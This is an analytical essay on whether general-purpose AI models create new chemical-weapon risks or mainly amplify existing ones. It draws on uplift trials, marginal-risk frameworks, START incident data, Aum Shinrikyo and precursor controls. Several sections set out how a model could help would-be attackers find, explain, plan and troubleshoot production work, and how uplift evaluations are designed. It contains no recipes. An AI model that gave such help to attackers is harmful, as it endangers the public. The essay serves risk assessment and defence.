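# Whether general-purpose AI models create new chemical risks or mainly amplify existing ones

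## What would make a chemical risk new rather than amplified?

General-purpose AI models are trained on broad data and can be used for many kinds of task. The best known are large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which can explain a reaction, summarise a paper or help plan an experiment. Chemical knowledge that is useful in medicine and industry can also help someone poison people, so researchers and governments have asked whether these models make chemical attacks more likely. They often consider this alongside the other CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), which are usually grouped together because they can cause mass casualties. Some hold that the models mainly make existing dangers easier to reach, while others think they provide capabilities that individuals, or the world as a whole, did not have before.

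*General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025), a long review of what such models can do for chemists, states the milder view in one sentence: the models alone may not create new risks, but they can amplify existing ones. The only paper it cites for this is *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), which is about biology.

The source only loosely supports the claim. Peppin and colleagues reviewed the published evidence on whether language models help people find information and plan a biological attack, and whether specialised biological design tools help them make novel agents. They found the studies of both thin and often speculative, and concluded that the models of the day posed no immediate risk. The evidence they had suggested that getting information through a public language model did not meaningfully raise the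 risk beyond what the internet already allowed. This casts doubt on amplification itself, which the claim affirms. They treated novel agents as a matter for the specialised tools, so their conclusion about language models has little bearing on whether those models create new risks. The experiments they drew on also used models from 2023 and early 2024, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which newer systems have long since surpassed.

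In the journal version of the review, *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2026) dropped the sentence from their discussion of safety. They now write that specialised equipment, regulated reagents and hard-won expertise limit the risk at present, but that the models are "progressively overcoming these barriers". Their evidence for this concerns expertise and comes from tests in biology. On reagents, they note that the supply of precursors (chemicals from which others are made) remains regulated. So they have become more worried, but they still describe the danger as amplification.

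The original sentence also says "alone", so it could be true of a language model but false of a system someone builds around it. A language model by itself produces text, but people can connect it to search tools, laboratory equipment, or a specialised chemistry model, one trained on chemical data for a single kind of task, such as predicting toxicity or proposing molecules. Alampara and colleagues define a general-purpose model partly by its ability to serve as the core of an autonomous agent.

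### What counts as a weapon, and what an attack requires

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Under Article II, a toxic chemical or precursor is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. "Toxic" covers any chemical, whatever its origin, that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. The treaty also lists specific chemicals, but these lists guide inspections and do not limit the ban.

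This means that a chemical threat can be new when the molecule is not, and vice versa. An ordinary industrial chemical can become a weapon when its owner's intention changes, without any new chemistry. A poison that nobody had ever made would fall under the ban from the day it existed, even though it would not be on any inspector's list.

Someone who wants to do harm must also get through several stages, which researchers call an attack chain: planning, acquiring materials, production, preparation for use, and delivery. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2026) treats each stage as a barrier that takes some mix of expertise and resources to pass. The paper adapts this idea from work on biological risk, and the steps it identifies as specific to chemistry are all in manufacture. Results about planning may therefore transfer fairly well from biology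 to chemistry, but the differences in manufacture are one reason to be careful with results about laboratory work.

How high each barrier stands depends on who is facing it. Campbell and colleagues distinguish three kinds of actor:

- low-resource actors, who are laypeople with no real understanding of chemical synthesis or machine learning and nothing beyond what ordinary shops sell
- moderate-resource actors, who are committed and reasonably knowledgeable individuals or small groups with some access to equipment and specialist suppliers
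- high-resource actors, who are in effect states, able to recruit experts and spend years on the work

The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* covers a similar range of possibilities, from state programmes to terrorist and criminal groups to lone individuals.

These actors differ partly in their tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly or not at all. In chemistry, it includes knowing the fine points of a procedure, seeing problems coming, and knowing what to do when something goes wrong. In their preprint, Alampara and colleagues describe it both as knowledge that people cannot readily put into words and as knowledge that they normally pass on by word of mouth, which do not quite agree. A language model will struggle to teach the skill if people cannot put it into words, but if experienced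 chemists could explain it and seldom write it down, a model that answers follow-up questions might supply a good deal of it.

### Three meanings of "new"

Much of the disagreement over whether AI creates new chemical risks seems to arise because people use "new" in at least three ways.

- New to the world: a weapon that nobody had, such as a toxic compound that no laboratory had ever made.
- New to a person: an ability that some individual or group lacked, even if others have had it for a long time.
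- New in scale: a total risk large enough to need a different response, even if every part of it is familiar.

The same finding can count as amplification on one of these readings and as a new risk on another. Suppose a trial showed that people who had taken one chemistry course could, with a model's help, complete a production step that trained chemists have managed for decades, and that similar people with only a search engine could not. This is amplification in terms of which weapons are possible, because the trial added none. But the ability is new for the people in the trial and for anyone who has to guard against them. The trial could not show whether the risk is new in scale, because that depends on how many such people would want to use the ability and on what would stop them at the other stages.

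Arguments often switch between these meanings. Peppin and colleagues quote the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which concluded in January 2024 that language models did not significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon, because they provided no information beyond what was on the internet. The commission drew a conclusion about risk from a premise about what is new to the world. That inference also requires that people who could in principle find and understand the information were already doing so. This may have been roughly true at the time, but the absence of new information does not establish it.

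Some researchers use "new" more broadly. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) gives sexual images of specific people, made without their consent, as an example of a new risk from AI. It notes that people had long made such images with Photoshop, but AI made this easy for non-experts, so the risk is new only in who can create it. The paper also describes a risk that is new in scale, because AI-generated images of child abuse may overwhelm police resources. Under the chemistry review's narrower use of "new", both might count as amplified risks.

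Whether an ability that is new to a person counts as a new risk should depend on who the person is, what they intend, and whether they had another practical way to gain it. Otherwise, almost everything that teaches would create a new risk, including textbooks and university courses. A chemistry degree takes years and brings the student into contact with teachers and colleagues. Help that an AI model gives in private in an afternoon differs on both counts, if it really works.

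Which meaning of "new" matters also depends on the actor. A state with a chemical industry already has the expertise, so the main open question is whether AI could give it a weapon new to the world. For a layperson, almost any working capability would be new.

"New in scale" is the hardest of the three to define, because somebody has to decide where a different response becomes necessary. Suppose, with invented figures, that a police force can properly follow up twenty serious leads a year. If leads rise from ten a year to fifteen, the force can work as before, but if they rise to forty, half go unexamined and it needs another way of working. AI developers set comparable thresholds for their own products, called capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said that it will add safeguards or hold back a release.

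An amplified risk can still be large. A hundredfold rise in an old danger could easily do more harm than a new weapon that hardly anyone can make.

### Measuring what a model adds

Studies of this question rely heavily on the concept of uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift for weapons as the gain in a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out high-consequence misuse, beyond what public tools alone allow. The paper argues that a dangerous output from a model is not enough to establish uplift. A study has to fix in advance who the users are, what they may consult without the model, which parts of an attack are in scope, how experts will score the results, and how large a difference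 counts.

Each of these choices can change the answer. Participants in such studies are usually novices with little or no training in the relevant science, but the limits vary. For chemistry, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college-level course and excluded anyone who had finished a degree in the field. They counted only attacks meant to cause at least a hundred casualties. A study with those rules might find no uplift from a model that helped complete beginners or helped with smaller attacks, though such a model could still concern the police.

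They also separate two kinds of help. Generative uplift is the gain from using the model to write a plan from nothing. They measure it by comparing a group that has the model with others that have a search engine. Revisionist uplift is the gain from using the model to improve an existing plan. They measure it by having one group plan without the model, then revise with it on a second day. No group revised its plans for a second day without the model, so some of any improvement could come from the extra time rather than the AI.

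Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools, such as web search, already allow. It is broader than uplift, which concerns a person's performance at a task, because it covers the effect on society, including how many people would attempt an attack and whether existing defences would stop them. A model could give large uplift in planning but add little marginal risk if would-be attackers then fail to get the materials. Conversely, modest uplift across a great many users might add up to a serious marginal risk.

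Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing marginal risk. The analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk without the model, and describes existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence of what the model adds, assesses how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues wrote the steps for open-weight models, whose parameters are published so that anyone can run and alter them, but the steps can also be applied to other models. When they applied them to seven earlier analyses of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, they found six incomplete. None of the seven dealt with chemical weapons. They noted that an incomplete analysis may still be correct, but does not by itself show an increase in risk.

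The scheme requires the analyst to start by naming a threat, so it works for known dangers. Kapoor and colleagues say that it does not account for "unknown unknowns". It is well suited to finding amplification and abilities that are new to a person, but an analyst using it could miss a weapon that is new to the world. A low estimate of marginal risk is therefore weak evidence that no such weapon will appear.

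How much risk a model adds depends on the baseline. The same model may add a lot compared with web search and very little compared with other models already on the market. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats an open-weight release as adding minimal risk if it merely repeats what is cheap and accessible elsewhere. That is reasonable for a single decision about a single model, but an assessor who always uses last year's models as the baseline will miss increases that build up over many releases. If each of five releases raised the chance of a successful attack by a tenth over the release before it (the figures are again invented), each increase would look small, but the total rise would be 61%, since 1.1^5 is about 1.61.

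The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also cautions that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. It adds that a comparison made at release does not establish how much harm may follow, because users can later retrain an open-weight model and weaken its protections.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Simple arithmetic helps show how better information, which is what people mostly expect from a language model, affects the chance of an attack. All the numbers here are made up for illustration.

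Take a would-be attacker who has to pass four stages, with these chances of passing each: information 0.5, materials 0.2, production 0.2 and delivery 0.25. If the stages are independent, meaning that success at one tells us nothing about success at another, then the chance of passing all four is the product:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

The table shows what happens if the attacker has a model that either improves information only or also helps with production.

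| Case | Information | Materials | Production | Delivery | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5% |
| Better information | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.9% |
| Perfect information | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.0% |
| Better information and production | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.8% |

Better information alone can at most double the chance of success, because the probability of success at that stage starts at 0.5 and cannot exceed 1. Improving either materials or production alone can multiply the overall chance by at most five, because each starts at 0.2. The stages least likely to succeed have the most room for improvement, so it matters a great deal whether models help only with finding information or also with practical work.

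The ceiling depends on where the attacker starts. A complete beginner might have a 0.05 chance of success at the information stage instead of 0.5, giving an overall chance of 0.05%. If a model raises the chance at that stage to 0.9, the beginner's overall chance also reaches 0.9%, an eighteenfold rise. The model has then supplied nearly all of the beginner's chance, whereas it has not quite doubled that of the attacker who started at 0.5. In this arithmetic, the difference between amplifying a person's ability and giving them a new one is a matter of degree.

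The discussion so far covers one attempt by one person. Expected harm over a period is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm from each success. Ten attempts with a 0.5% chance of success each give 0.05 expected successes and about a 5% chance of at least one. With forty attempts at the same chance each, the expected number of successes rises to 0.2 and the chance of at least one to about 18%. A model could cause this increase without making anyone more competent, by making the project look feasible to people who would otherwise have dropped the idea. A trial that measures only how well participants perform would miss this effect, because the researchers assign the task and participants don't have to decide whether to try.

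The increases also multiply. Forty attempts at 1.8% each give 0.72 expected successes, more than fourteen times the starting figure of 0.05, and roughly an even chance of at least one success. This total should be lower, because the extra attempts would probably come from less capable people. If the thirty newcomers each had a 0.1% chance and the original ten stayed at 0.5%, the expected number would rise only from 0.05 to 0.08.

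The assumption that the stages are independent is the weakest part of this estimate, and it can make the result too high or too low. Money, patience and training help at several stages. Suppose half of all attackers have a 0.4 chance of success at each of the materials and production stages, and the other half have no chance at either. The average for each stage is still 0.2, as in the table. But attackers pass both stages more often than the averages suggest, so the overall chance is 1%, twice what multiplying the averages gives.

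Better information can also help attackers less when the stages are linked. Suppose half of all attackers are trained and always pass the information stage, while the other half are untrained and never do, so the average chance of passing is again 0.5. Now a model gives everyone perfect information. If the untrained half then always fail at production, more attackers pass the information stage but the overall chance of success does not change. This is close to what people mean when they say that tacit knowledge protects us.

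The doubling limit holds only if the model provides nothing beyond information. A model that explains a procedure may also help someone work out why it failed, and a good choice in planning can make every later stage easier. The model would then raise the probability of success at several stages, as in the last row of the table, where the gain is 3.6 times rather than double. Someone who gets advice after a failure may also retry a stage, which a single fixed probability per stage doesn't account for.

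One practical remedy, used by Gupta and colleagues, is to have experts estimate the chance of success for each stage of a plan and, separately, the chance that the whole plan would end in delivery of a weapon. If the estimate for the whole plan differs much from the product of the stage estimates, the experts either see the stages as linked or are judging them inconsistently.

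## How hard is a chemical attack without AI?

The worked example used invented probabilities because there are hardly any good real ones. The nearest substitute is a count of past plots by how far they got. The *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*, from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, collects ideologically motivated incidents from public sources. Gupta and colleagues needed benchmarks for their uplift trial, so they took from the database every plot with an apparent intent to release an agent.

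| Type of plot | Plots | Led to use | 100 or more casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 (55%) | 11 (3%) |
| Biological | 89 | 23 (26%) | 0 |
| Radiological | 42 | 3 (7%) | 0 |

Of the 214 chemical plots that reached use, 11 (about 5%) caused a hundred or more casualties. People who seriously tried to release a toxic chemical have quite often succeeded, much more often than with biological agents, but they have rarely hurt large numbers of people. "Casualties" must include the injured here, because eleven events with a hundred deaths each would total 1,100 deaths, and *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) reports only 546 known deaths from all CBRN attacks in a later START database covering 1990 to 2024.

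The 55% probably overstates how often would-be attackers succeed in releasing something. Gupta and colleagues left out vague "protoplots", such as a laptop full of information with no other sign of a plan, and a plot that someone quietly drops may never reach a court or a newspaper. If another 387 people (an invented figure) had tried and given up unnoticed, the share reaching use would fall to 28%, and the share causing a hundred casualties to 1.4%.

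The 5% figure is more reliable, because a release is harder to miss than a plan. But it rests on eleven cases, and even if every release were independent of the others, a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 3% to 9%. The 214 uses also include crude and ineffective ones, because *A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN* (Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci, 2014) classed any use of an agent as an attack.

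The largest gap in POICN is ordinary crime, which it excludes by design. START has since built a small trial database of criminal cases, mostly from 2014 to 2023. Individuals acting alone were responsible for 87% of its 71 events, which together caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. POICN has 593 events over 35 years, with at least 5,845 injuries. The criminal sample is too small and too skewed towards notable cases to give a rate, but looking only at terrorism misses a good deal of the harm.

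Binder lists other weaknesses. Some events become public only years later. The number of deaths is unknown for 28 of the 284 attacks and attempted attacks, and the number of injuries for 38. American cases are probably over-represented, because US courts publish more than most other countries' courts.

According to Binder, violent non-state actors generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. START's records of individuals include twelve people who each carried out a plot that killed five or more, and these plots caused 203 deaths in total. All twelve had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education, so killing on that scale has not required much expertise. The evidence on education is thin, though. START could establish it for only 148 of the 541 people it recorded, and most of those 148 had at least some university education.

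Ideologically motivated CBRN events have generally declined since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. Over the same period, the internet made far more chemistry easy to find. If finding information had been the main obstacle, we would expect events to have increased, or at least not declined. But other things changed too, including counter-terrorism policing after 2001 and the rise and collapse of the Islamic State, so the decline is only moderate evidence against the view that better information alone will lead to many more attacks.

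### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had more of what a chemical attack requires than almost any other non-state group. One of its leaders put its net worth in 1995 at about $1.5 billion. It recruited scientists and engineers, bought good production equipment openly, and built a plant designed to make the nerve agent sarin by the tonne. It had several years to work with little interference.

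Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attacks, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed about twenty people and injured thousands. This was far less harm than the cult wanted. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, hoped to start a war between the United States and Japan and topple the Japanese government, according to *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism*.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the most detailed study of the cult's weapons work, for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. His team interviewed former members. The study's second edition, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), drew further on insiders to describe the difficulties the cult ran into.

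The cult tried biology first. It opened a laboratory in 1990 and made several releases over the next few years, with no known human casualties. It began serious chemical work in 1993 and killed people with sarin about a year later. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports Danzig's explanation that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, whereas someone with the right training in chemistry can follow a recipe. The cult's chief biologist had specialised in viruses but was trying to produce bacteria. Its chemists were doing more familiar work and could buy what they needed on the open market.

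Poor organisation, rather than a lack of textbook knowledge, helps explain why Aum Shinrikyo's chemical programme fell short. Senior members ran the projects themselves, down to driving the trucks, and exaggerated their progress to please the cult's leader, Asahara. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) blame unchecked fantastical thinking, constraints imposed by the cult's own ideology, and capricious leadership. The police were remarkably lax, but even their occasional attention made the cult shelve its weapons programmes several times.

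Practical skill was a problem too. An accident in the summer of 1994 put the sarin plant out of action, and that autumn the cult tried and failed to hire Russian chemical-weapons engineers. Its own scientists, mostly young and inexperienced, could make the agent, but none seem to have run such a plant before. When the cult learned that police raids were coming, it attacked the subway with a hastily made batch and a crude delivery method.

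A language model that offered no more than a textbook would plausibly have made little difference to Aum's chemical program. One that could diagnose faults like an experienced engineer would have addressed a skills shortage that the cult tried to fix by recruiting abroad. Advice could have helped more in the biological program, where the wrong specialist was in charge and the staff kept making technical mistakes. No model would have fixed the problems caused by Asahara's leadership, but a smaller and more sensible group would not have had them.

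The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* (2018) is more alarmed, stressing that the cult made its agents without a state's help and arguing that with perhaps a little more time or luck it could have killed tens of thousands. This seems too strong, because deaths on that scale would have required a working plant, a good product, competent delivery and continued police inattention, and the cult never had all of these at once.

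The worry still has some basis, because a group that can fail repeatedly without being caught is much more likely to succeed eventually than on any single attempt. Danzig found it striking that the cult kept returning to these weapons after its failures. The police did not connect the cult with the Matsumoto attack until after the Tokyo attack, so it got a second chance to use sarin.

Aum is weaker evidence about individuals. A layperson has no chemists to help them, so lack of knowledge could well be the first thing that stops them, even though it wasn't what stopped Aum. They also lack money, a plant and staff, which a model does not supply.

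### Controls on materials

Muir (1999), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, lists the control of materials and know-how among the issues that the Aum case raises. Governments have had more ways to control materials, because published information is hard to withdraw, while a supplier can refuse to sell a chemical however much the buyer knows.

The controls work at three levels. Internationally, the Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the chemicals it lists into three schedules:

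- Schedule 1 covers chemical weapons agents and close precursors with little or no peaceful use. A member state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.
- Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses, generally in modest quantities.
- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities but that can also serve as weapons or precursors.

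Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare plants that handle more than set amounts of certain chemicals, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, can inspect them. The treaty also restricts trade in these chemicals with the few countries that have not joined.

Export controls are a second barrier. The main forum is the Australia Group, an informal arrangement that began in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons made partly with imported supplies. Its members keep common lists of precursors and of equipment that could serve a weapons programme, and each requires export licences for them under its own law. Licensing officers consider who the buyer is and how they plan to use the goods. The system is better suited to catching a state's procurement network than a purchase inside one country.

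National rules are meant to cover that last case. In Britain, members of the public need a licence to buy certain poisons, and sellers must report suspicious transactions. In 2007, the United States began requiring sites with large holdings of dangerous chemicals to assess their security and protect the chemicals, but Congress let the programme's authority lapse in 2023.

Aum bought its supplies before many of these controls existed. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force only in 1997, and Japan had no specific law against making sarin until a month after the subway attack. How easily the cult equipped itself is therefore poor evidence of how easy it would be today.

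All these controls are limited because industry, farms and water works need large amounts of toxic chemicals, and a government cannot treat every customer as a suspect. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) says that starting materials and instructions for chemical weapons are already widely available and have lowered the barriers to misuse. Most of the US agencies its committee surveyed said that people planning chemical attacks tend to be opportunistic about what they misuse. The controls are also weak against insiders. Binder found a relatively high level of insider involvement in the criminal cases, and an employee with legitimate access does not need to get past a supplier.

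The barrier is therefore high for the classic military agents and much lower for common industrial chemicals, which are usually less lethal. Precursor controls and a lack of specialist knowledge may not be much of an obstacle to an attacker who uses whatever is at hand.

### States

The governments behind the gravest recent uses of chemical weapons already had the knowledge they needed. In August 2013, Syrian government forces attacked Ghouta, outside Damascus, with sarin. The US government estimated that 1,429 people died. Other estimates were lower, some in the hundreds. By the US estimate, the attack killed more than twice as many people as START has recorded for all violent non-state actors in 35 years.

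Syria joined the Convention that autumn. Koblentz (2026) recounts in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the OPCW had verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile by the following year, but President Bashar al-Assad went on using chemical weapons. International investigators attributed several later chlorine attacks to his forces. Chlorine is on none of the Convention's three schedules because it is widely used to treat water and make plastics, so destroying the declared stockpile could not remove Syria's means of carrying out chemical attacks.

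Russia, also a member of the Convention, has used a choking agent that dates from the First World War against Ukrainian forces. Both governments had the chemists, the materials and the means of delivery. The prospect of punishment might have restrained them, but it evidently wasn't enough.

### Does talk of AI distract from these threats?

Arnold and Mauroni (2026) argue in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that discussion of unconventional weapons has become "so fantastical as to be unserious", with hypothetical AI-enabled biological weapons making headlines while Russia uses real chemical weapons. They see this as part of a cycle. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, speculative scenarios, often from people in adjacent or unrelated fields, drowned out specialists, and actual events then repeatedly surprised the United States. They recommend using data on current trends more often in decisions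 and better defining collaborations with researchers and the private sector, at a time when the government is shedding its own experts.

History gives them some support. After Aum and the anthrax letters of 2001, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with one of these weapons within five or ten years. *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism* cites those forecasts as a cautionary tale. Judging by the record described above, someone setting priorities for chemical security alone would start with states, insurgents, and criminals with access to industrial chemicals. At least 43% of the attacks in START's database occurred amid an active insurgency.

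But experts who reasoned from past behaviour have also been wrong. Before Aum, many of them doubted that a terrorist group would want to kill on a large scale or could make chemical weapons on its own. Past frequencies reflect the abilities and motives of the time, so they are a weak guide if abilities change. In *CBRN Terrorism*, Binder and Ackerman (2023) think that technologies that make acquisition easier could, over time, raise the potential for a genuine mass-destruction event. They also warn the authorities against exaggerating the threat, which puts them fairly close to Arnold and Mauroni.

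The historical record is still a fairly good guide to factors that AI doesn't change, such as who wants to attack, how well suppliers check their customers, and how often police discover plots by chance. It is a poor guide to how many people would complete the stages that require knowledge if they had a capable AI adviser. START's latest round of data collection also ended in June 2024, before today's models existed.

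Any effect of AI on the rate of chemical attacks would be slow to show up in the historical record. Suppose attacks with a hundred or more casualties happen at random, at an average of 0.4 a year, or about eleven in 27 years. The chance of a year with none is then 67%. If AI doubled the rate, that chance would still be 45%, so a year without such an attack would be only slight evidence that the rate hadn't changed.

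## How could easier access to information raise the risk?

In the information-access threat model, AI raises the risk by making relevant knowledge easier to find, understand and use. If a lack of knowledge stops some would-be attackers, easier access could enable more of them to carry out attacks. Under this model, AI would give people abilities they lacked, without creating new kinds of weapons.

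### From biosecurity to chemistry

The concern that easier access to information could raise the risk predates chatbots. Peppin and colleagues trace it to a chapter by Christopher Cummings and four co-authors in Trump, Florin and colleagues' *Emerging Threats of Synthetic Biology and Biotechnology* (2021). Cummings's team counted the threats described in 133 peer-reviewed articles on biosecurity from 2014 to mid-2019. Access to information was well down the list, raised in twelve articles (9%). Nine (7%) raised lower barriers to misuse, while half discussed research that could be used for good or harm. The book's introduction says that misuse requires both the spread of information or know-how and the ability to use it to make and release something harmful. Much of the later argument is about how far AI affects that ability.

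In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink distinguished language models from biological design tools, which learn from biological data and help design proteins or other agents. He argued that language models mainly give more people access to existing capabilities, while design tools mainly increase the worst harm that a skilled group could do. Together, they could put that greater harm within more people's reach. Sandbrink called these risks largely speculative at the time. The two have since become harder to distinguish because language models can now operate specialised tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that the combination may have capabilities that evaluators miss when they test either part alone.

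Peppin and colleagues used much the same division. Their main criticism of the information-access threat model was that it stops too early, because finding information is only one of the first steps towards an attack. They knew of no empirical study linking a language model's help with finding information to success at later steps, and they wanted researchers to analyse the whole chain. They treated help with laboratory work and troubleshooting as a separate threat model, on which there was very little research. Their reassuring conclusion about language models therefore covers finding information and planning, and applies much less to helping someone rescue a failed experiment.

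In one sentence of their preprint, Alampara and colleagues extended the threat model from biology to chemistry by analogy. The analogy is reasonable, but two differences matter. If chemistry lends itself to recipes more than biology does, as Danzig thought, written information should be more useful there. On the other hand, as Sandbrink points out, some biological agents can spread from person to person. A chemical agent harms only the people it reaches, so a large attack needs a large quantity, which information alone cannot supply.

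The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found evidence that general-purpose models help novices make or obtain existing chemical and biological weapons, and help experts make them with less effort or design more dangerous ones. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the report's 2026 edition concluded that the models can provide detailed relevant information, including laboratory instructions and help with troubleshooting. Access to information therefore now includes practical help as well as looking things up.

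### Five kinds of help

The simplest way a model could raise the risk is by finding scattered facts. *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, recounts that when OpenAI assessed GPT-4 in 2023, it considered the model's ability to produce "publicly accessible but difficult-to-find information" a key risk. This ability helps mostly with planning. It would matter if people using a model found correct answers that people using a search engine missed. Finding the same answers a few hours sooner would make little difference to someone prepared to spend months on the project.

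Finding facts through a model may also be more private. *The potential terrorist use of large language models* (Nicolò Miotto, European Leadership Network, 2024) describes a 2017 plot in Australia, in which the Islamic State sent its operatives instructions online, and a 2018 plot in Cologne that relied on online tutorials. Such contacts and downloads can alert the police. A model could replace the middleman and the online group, although a company that hosts a model can also monitor its users. Records of how police discovered past plots would show how much they relied on these contacts and downloads.

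Second, a language model can explain material at the user's level. A search engine answers the questions a user thinks to ask, but a language model can also point out what they should have asked, which Sandbrink regards as an important difference. This help comes during planning, but it should make production more likely to succeed, because people who understand why a step matters are less likely to ruin it. Researchers could test this by having novices study with or without a model and then examining both groups without it. If the model group did no better, that would not be wholly reassuring, since an attacker could keep consulting the model instead of relying on memory.

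Models can also join facts into a plan, which may affect every later stage of an attack by reducing the number of people it needs. Sandbrink notes that the Soviet and Iraqi biological programmes had trouble coordinating large teams in secret. If one model can do the work of several specialists, a group can stay small and has fewer members who might talk. Good evidence would come from experts scoring complete plans without knowing which ones had AI help, and looking especially for mistakes that would make a plan fail later. In an early exercise at MIT, students without scientific training used chatbots to sketch a biological plot in an hour, but no comparison group used only the internet, so the exercise could not show what the chatbots added.

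Correcting mistakes is probably the most important of the five, because it affects production and preparation for use, where attackers with good information have failed. Someone describes what went wrong, the model suggests a cause, and they try again. A convincing written answer is weak evidence that this works. Showing that it works requires testing whether people improve on their second and third attempts at real laboratory work, using harmless tasks that need similar skills.

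Finally, a model might keep a discouraged person going. People who want to carry out a biological attack rarely have the expertise for it, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* suggests that AI could narrow that gap. Sandbrink also thinks that AI assistants could prompt more attempts by making laboratory feats look achievable. Such encouragement could matter at any stage, since people can give up at any point. Trials could at least record who quits and when, and case files might show whether someone carried on after a chatbot helped them overcome a setback. A model may also put people off by refusing to help or by honestly describing how hard and dangerous the work is.

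### Stewart's framework for production

In *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production* (2024), Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies starts from the production process and asks what a language model could contribute to it. He identifies five pathways and judges how far the models available at the time had progressed along each.

| What the model would do | Stewart's view in February 2024 |
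|---|---|
| Outline a production process | Possible, but books and the web probably cover it already |
| Diagnose problems as the user works | Possible from text, and perhaps soon from images and video |
| Write code to test designs or simulate steps | Likely to be a key area, at first by operating existing software |
| Design parts | Beyond current models |
| Send parts for manufacture | Not yet possible, but likely to follow once models can design them |

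For each pathway, Stewart asks whether the model can produce relevant output and whether that output adds anything to what is online, especially tacit knowledge. Stewart also asks whether blocking the output would be proportionate, whether the law already forbids it, and whether anyone could enforce a block when open models are spreading. Stewart thinks stopping models from outlining production processes would usually be disproportionate, because the outlines add so little.

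The framework covers all CBRN weapons, and its examples of simulation and design come from missiles, reactors and engines. The first two pathways seem the most relevant to chemical weapons. The framework also deals only with production, so it leaves out target selection and delivery.

Export controls are relevant to the second pathway because they already cover technical assistance with weapons. Stewart thinks a company could breach them if its model gives such assistance to foreign nationals. Governments evidently decided long ago that advice on a person's particular problem can be worth controlling in itself.

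Stewart warned that the limits of the 2024 models could disappear quickly, and some are disappearing. The Frontier Model Forum now describes AI systems as increasingly able to plan, coordinate and carry out complex work across specialised tools and services.

### Is the information already public?

Many sceptics reply that a chatbot only repeats what is on the internet. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says that much or all of the information is available to anyone "with above average search capabilities". *Public Safety*, a 2024 report from NTIA, the US agency that advises on telecommunications policy, found that no then-current model offered an advantage over open internet sources for these tasks.

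The Bulletin's wording leaves open the possibility that models help people with below-average search capabilities, who make up about half the population. The objection is also much weaker against the fourth kind of help than against the first, because a diagnosis of one person's failed attempt isn't already on the internet the way a published procedure is. The 2024 verdict is also dated. According to the forum post *How to solve AI biosecurity*, by April 2025 OpenAI thought its models were approaching the point where they could substantially increase the likelihood of bioterrorist attacks.

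According to the European Leadership Network, the Cologne plot showed that people with no prior expertise could produce a toxin from online tutorials alone. Access to information can therefore matter a great deal, but a model would add less for some simple weapons because that information was already online before chatbots existed.

### Are materials and skill the real limits?

A related objection is that models make information easier to get, but a lack of information was not what held attackers back. NTIA points out that design information may not be the highest barrier, because someone still has to make the agent, which takes expertise and equipment. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that for biological weapons, the skill to handle living organisms is a greater barrier than obtaining the organisms.

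Materials and skill limit attackers in different ways. A model can't supply a controlled precursor, though suppliers' checks may not always stop someone from buying one. Alampara and colleagues cite a red-team exercise (a test in which people play the attacker) in which real-world checks failed. Skill is closer to knowledge than materials are. The Islamic State carried out at least 76 chemical attacks between 2014 and 2017, while it held Mosul, but it used less deadly agents and caused relatively few casualties. The European Leadership Network attributes this mainly to the group's low level of expertise. If that is right, a group with territory, money and recruits still lacked know-how. A model would have raised the risk if it could have supplied that know-how.

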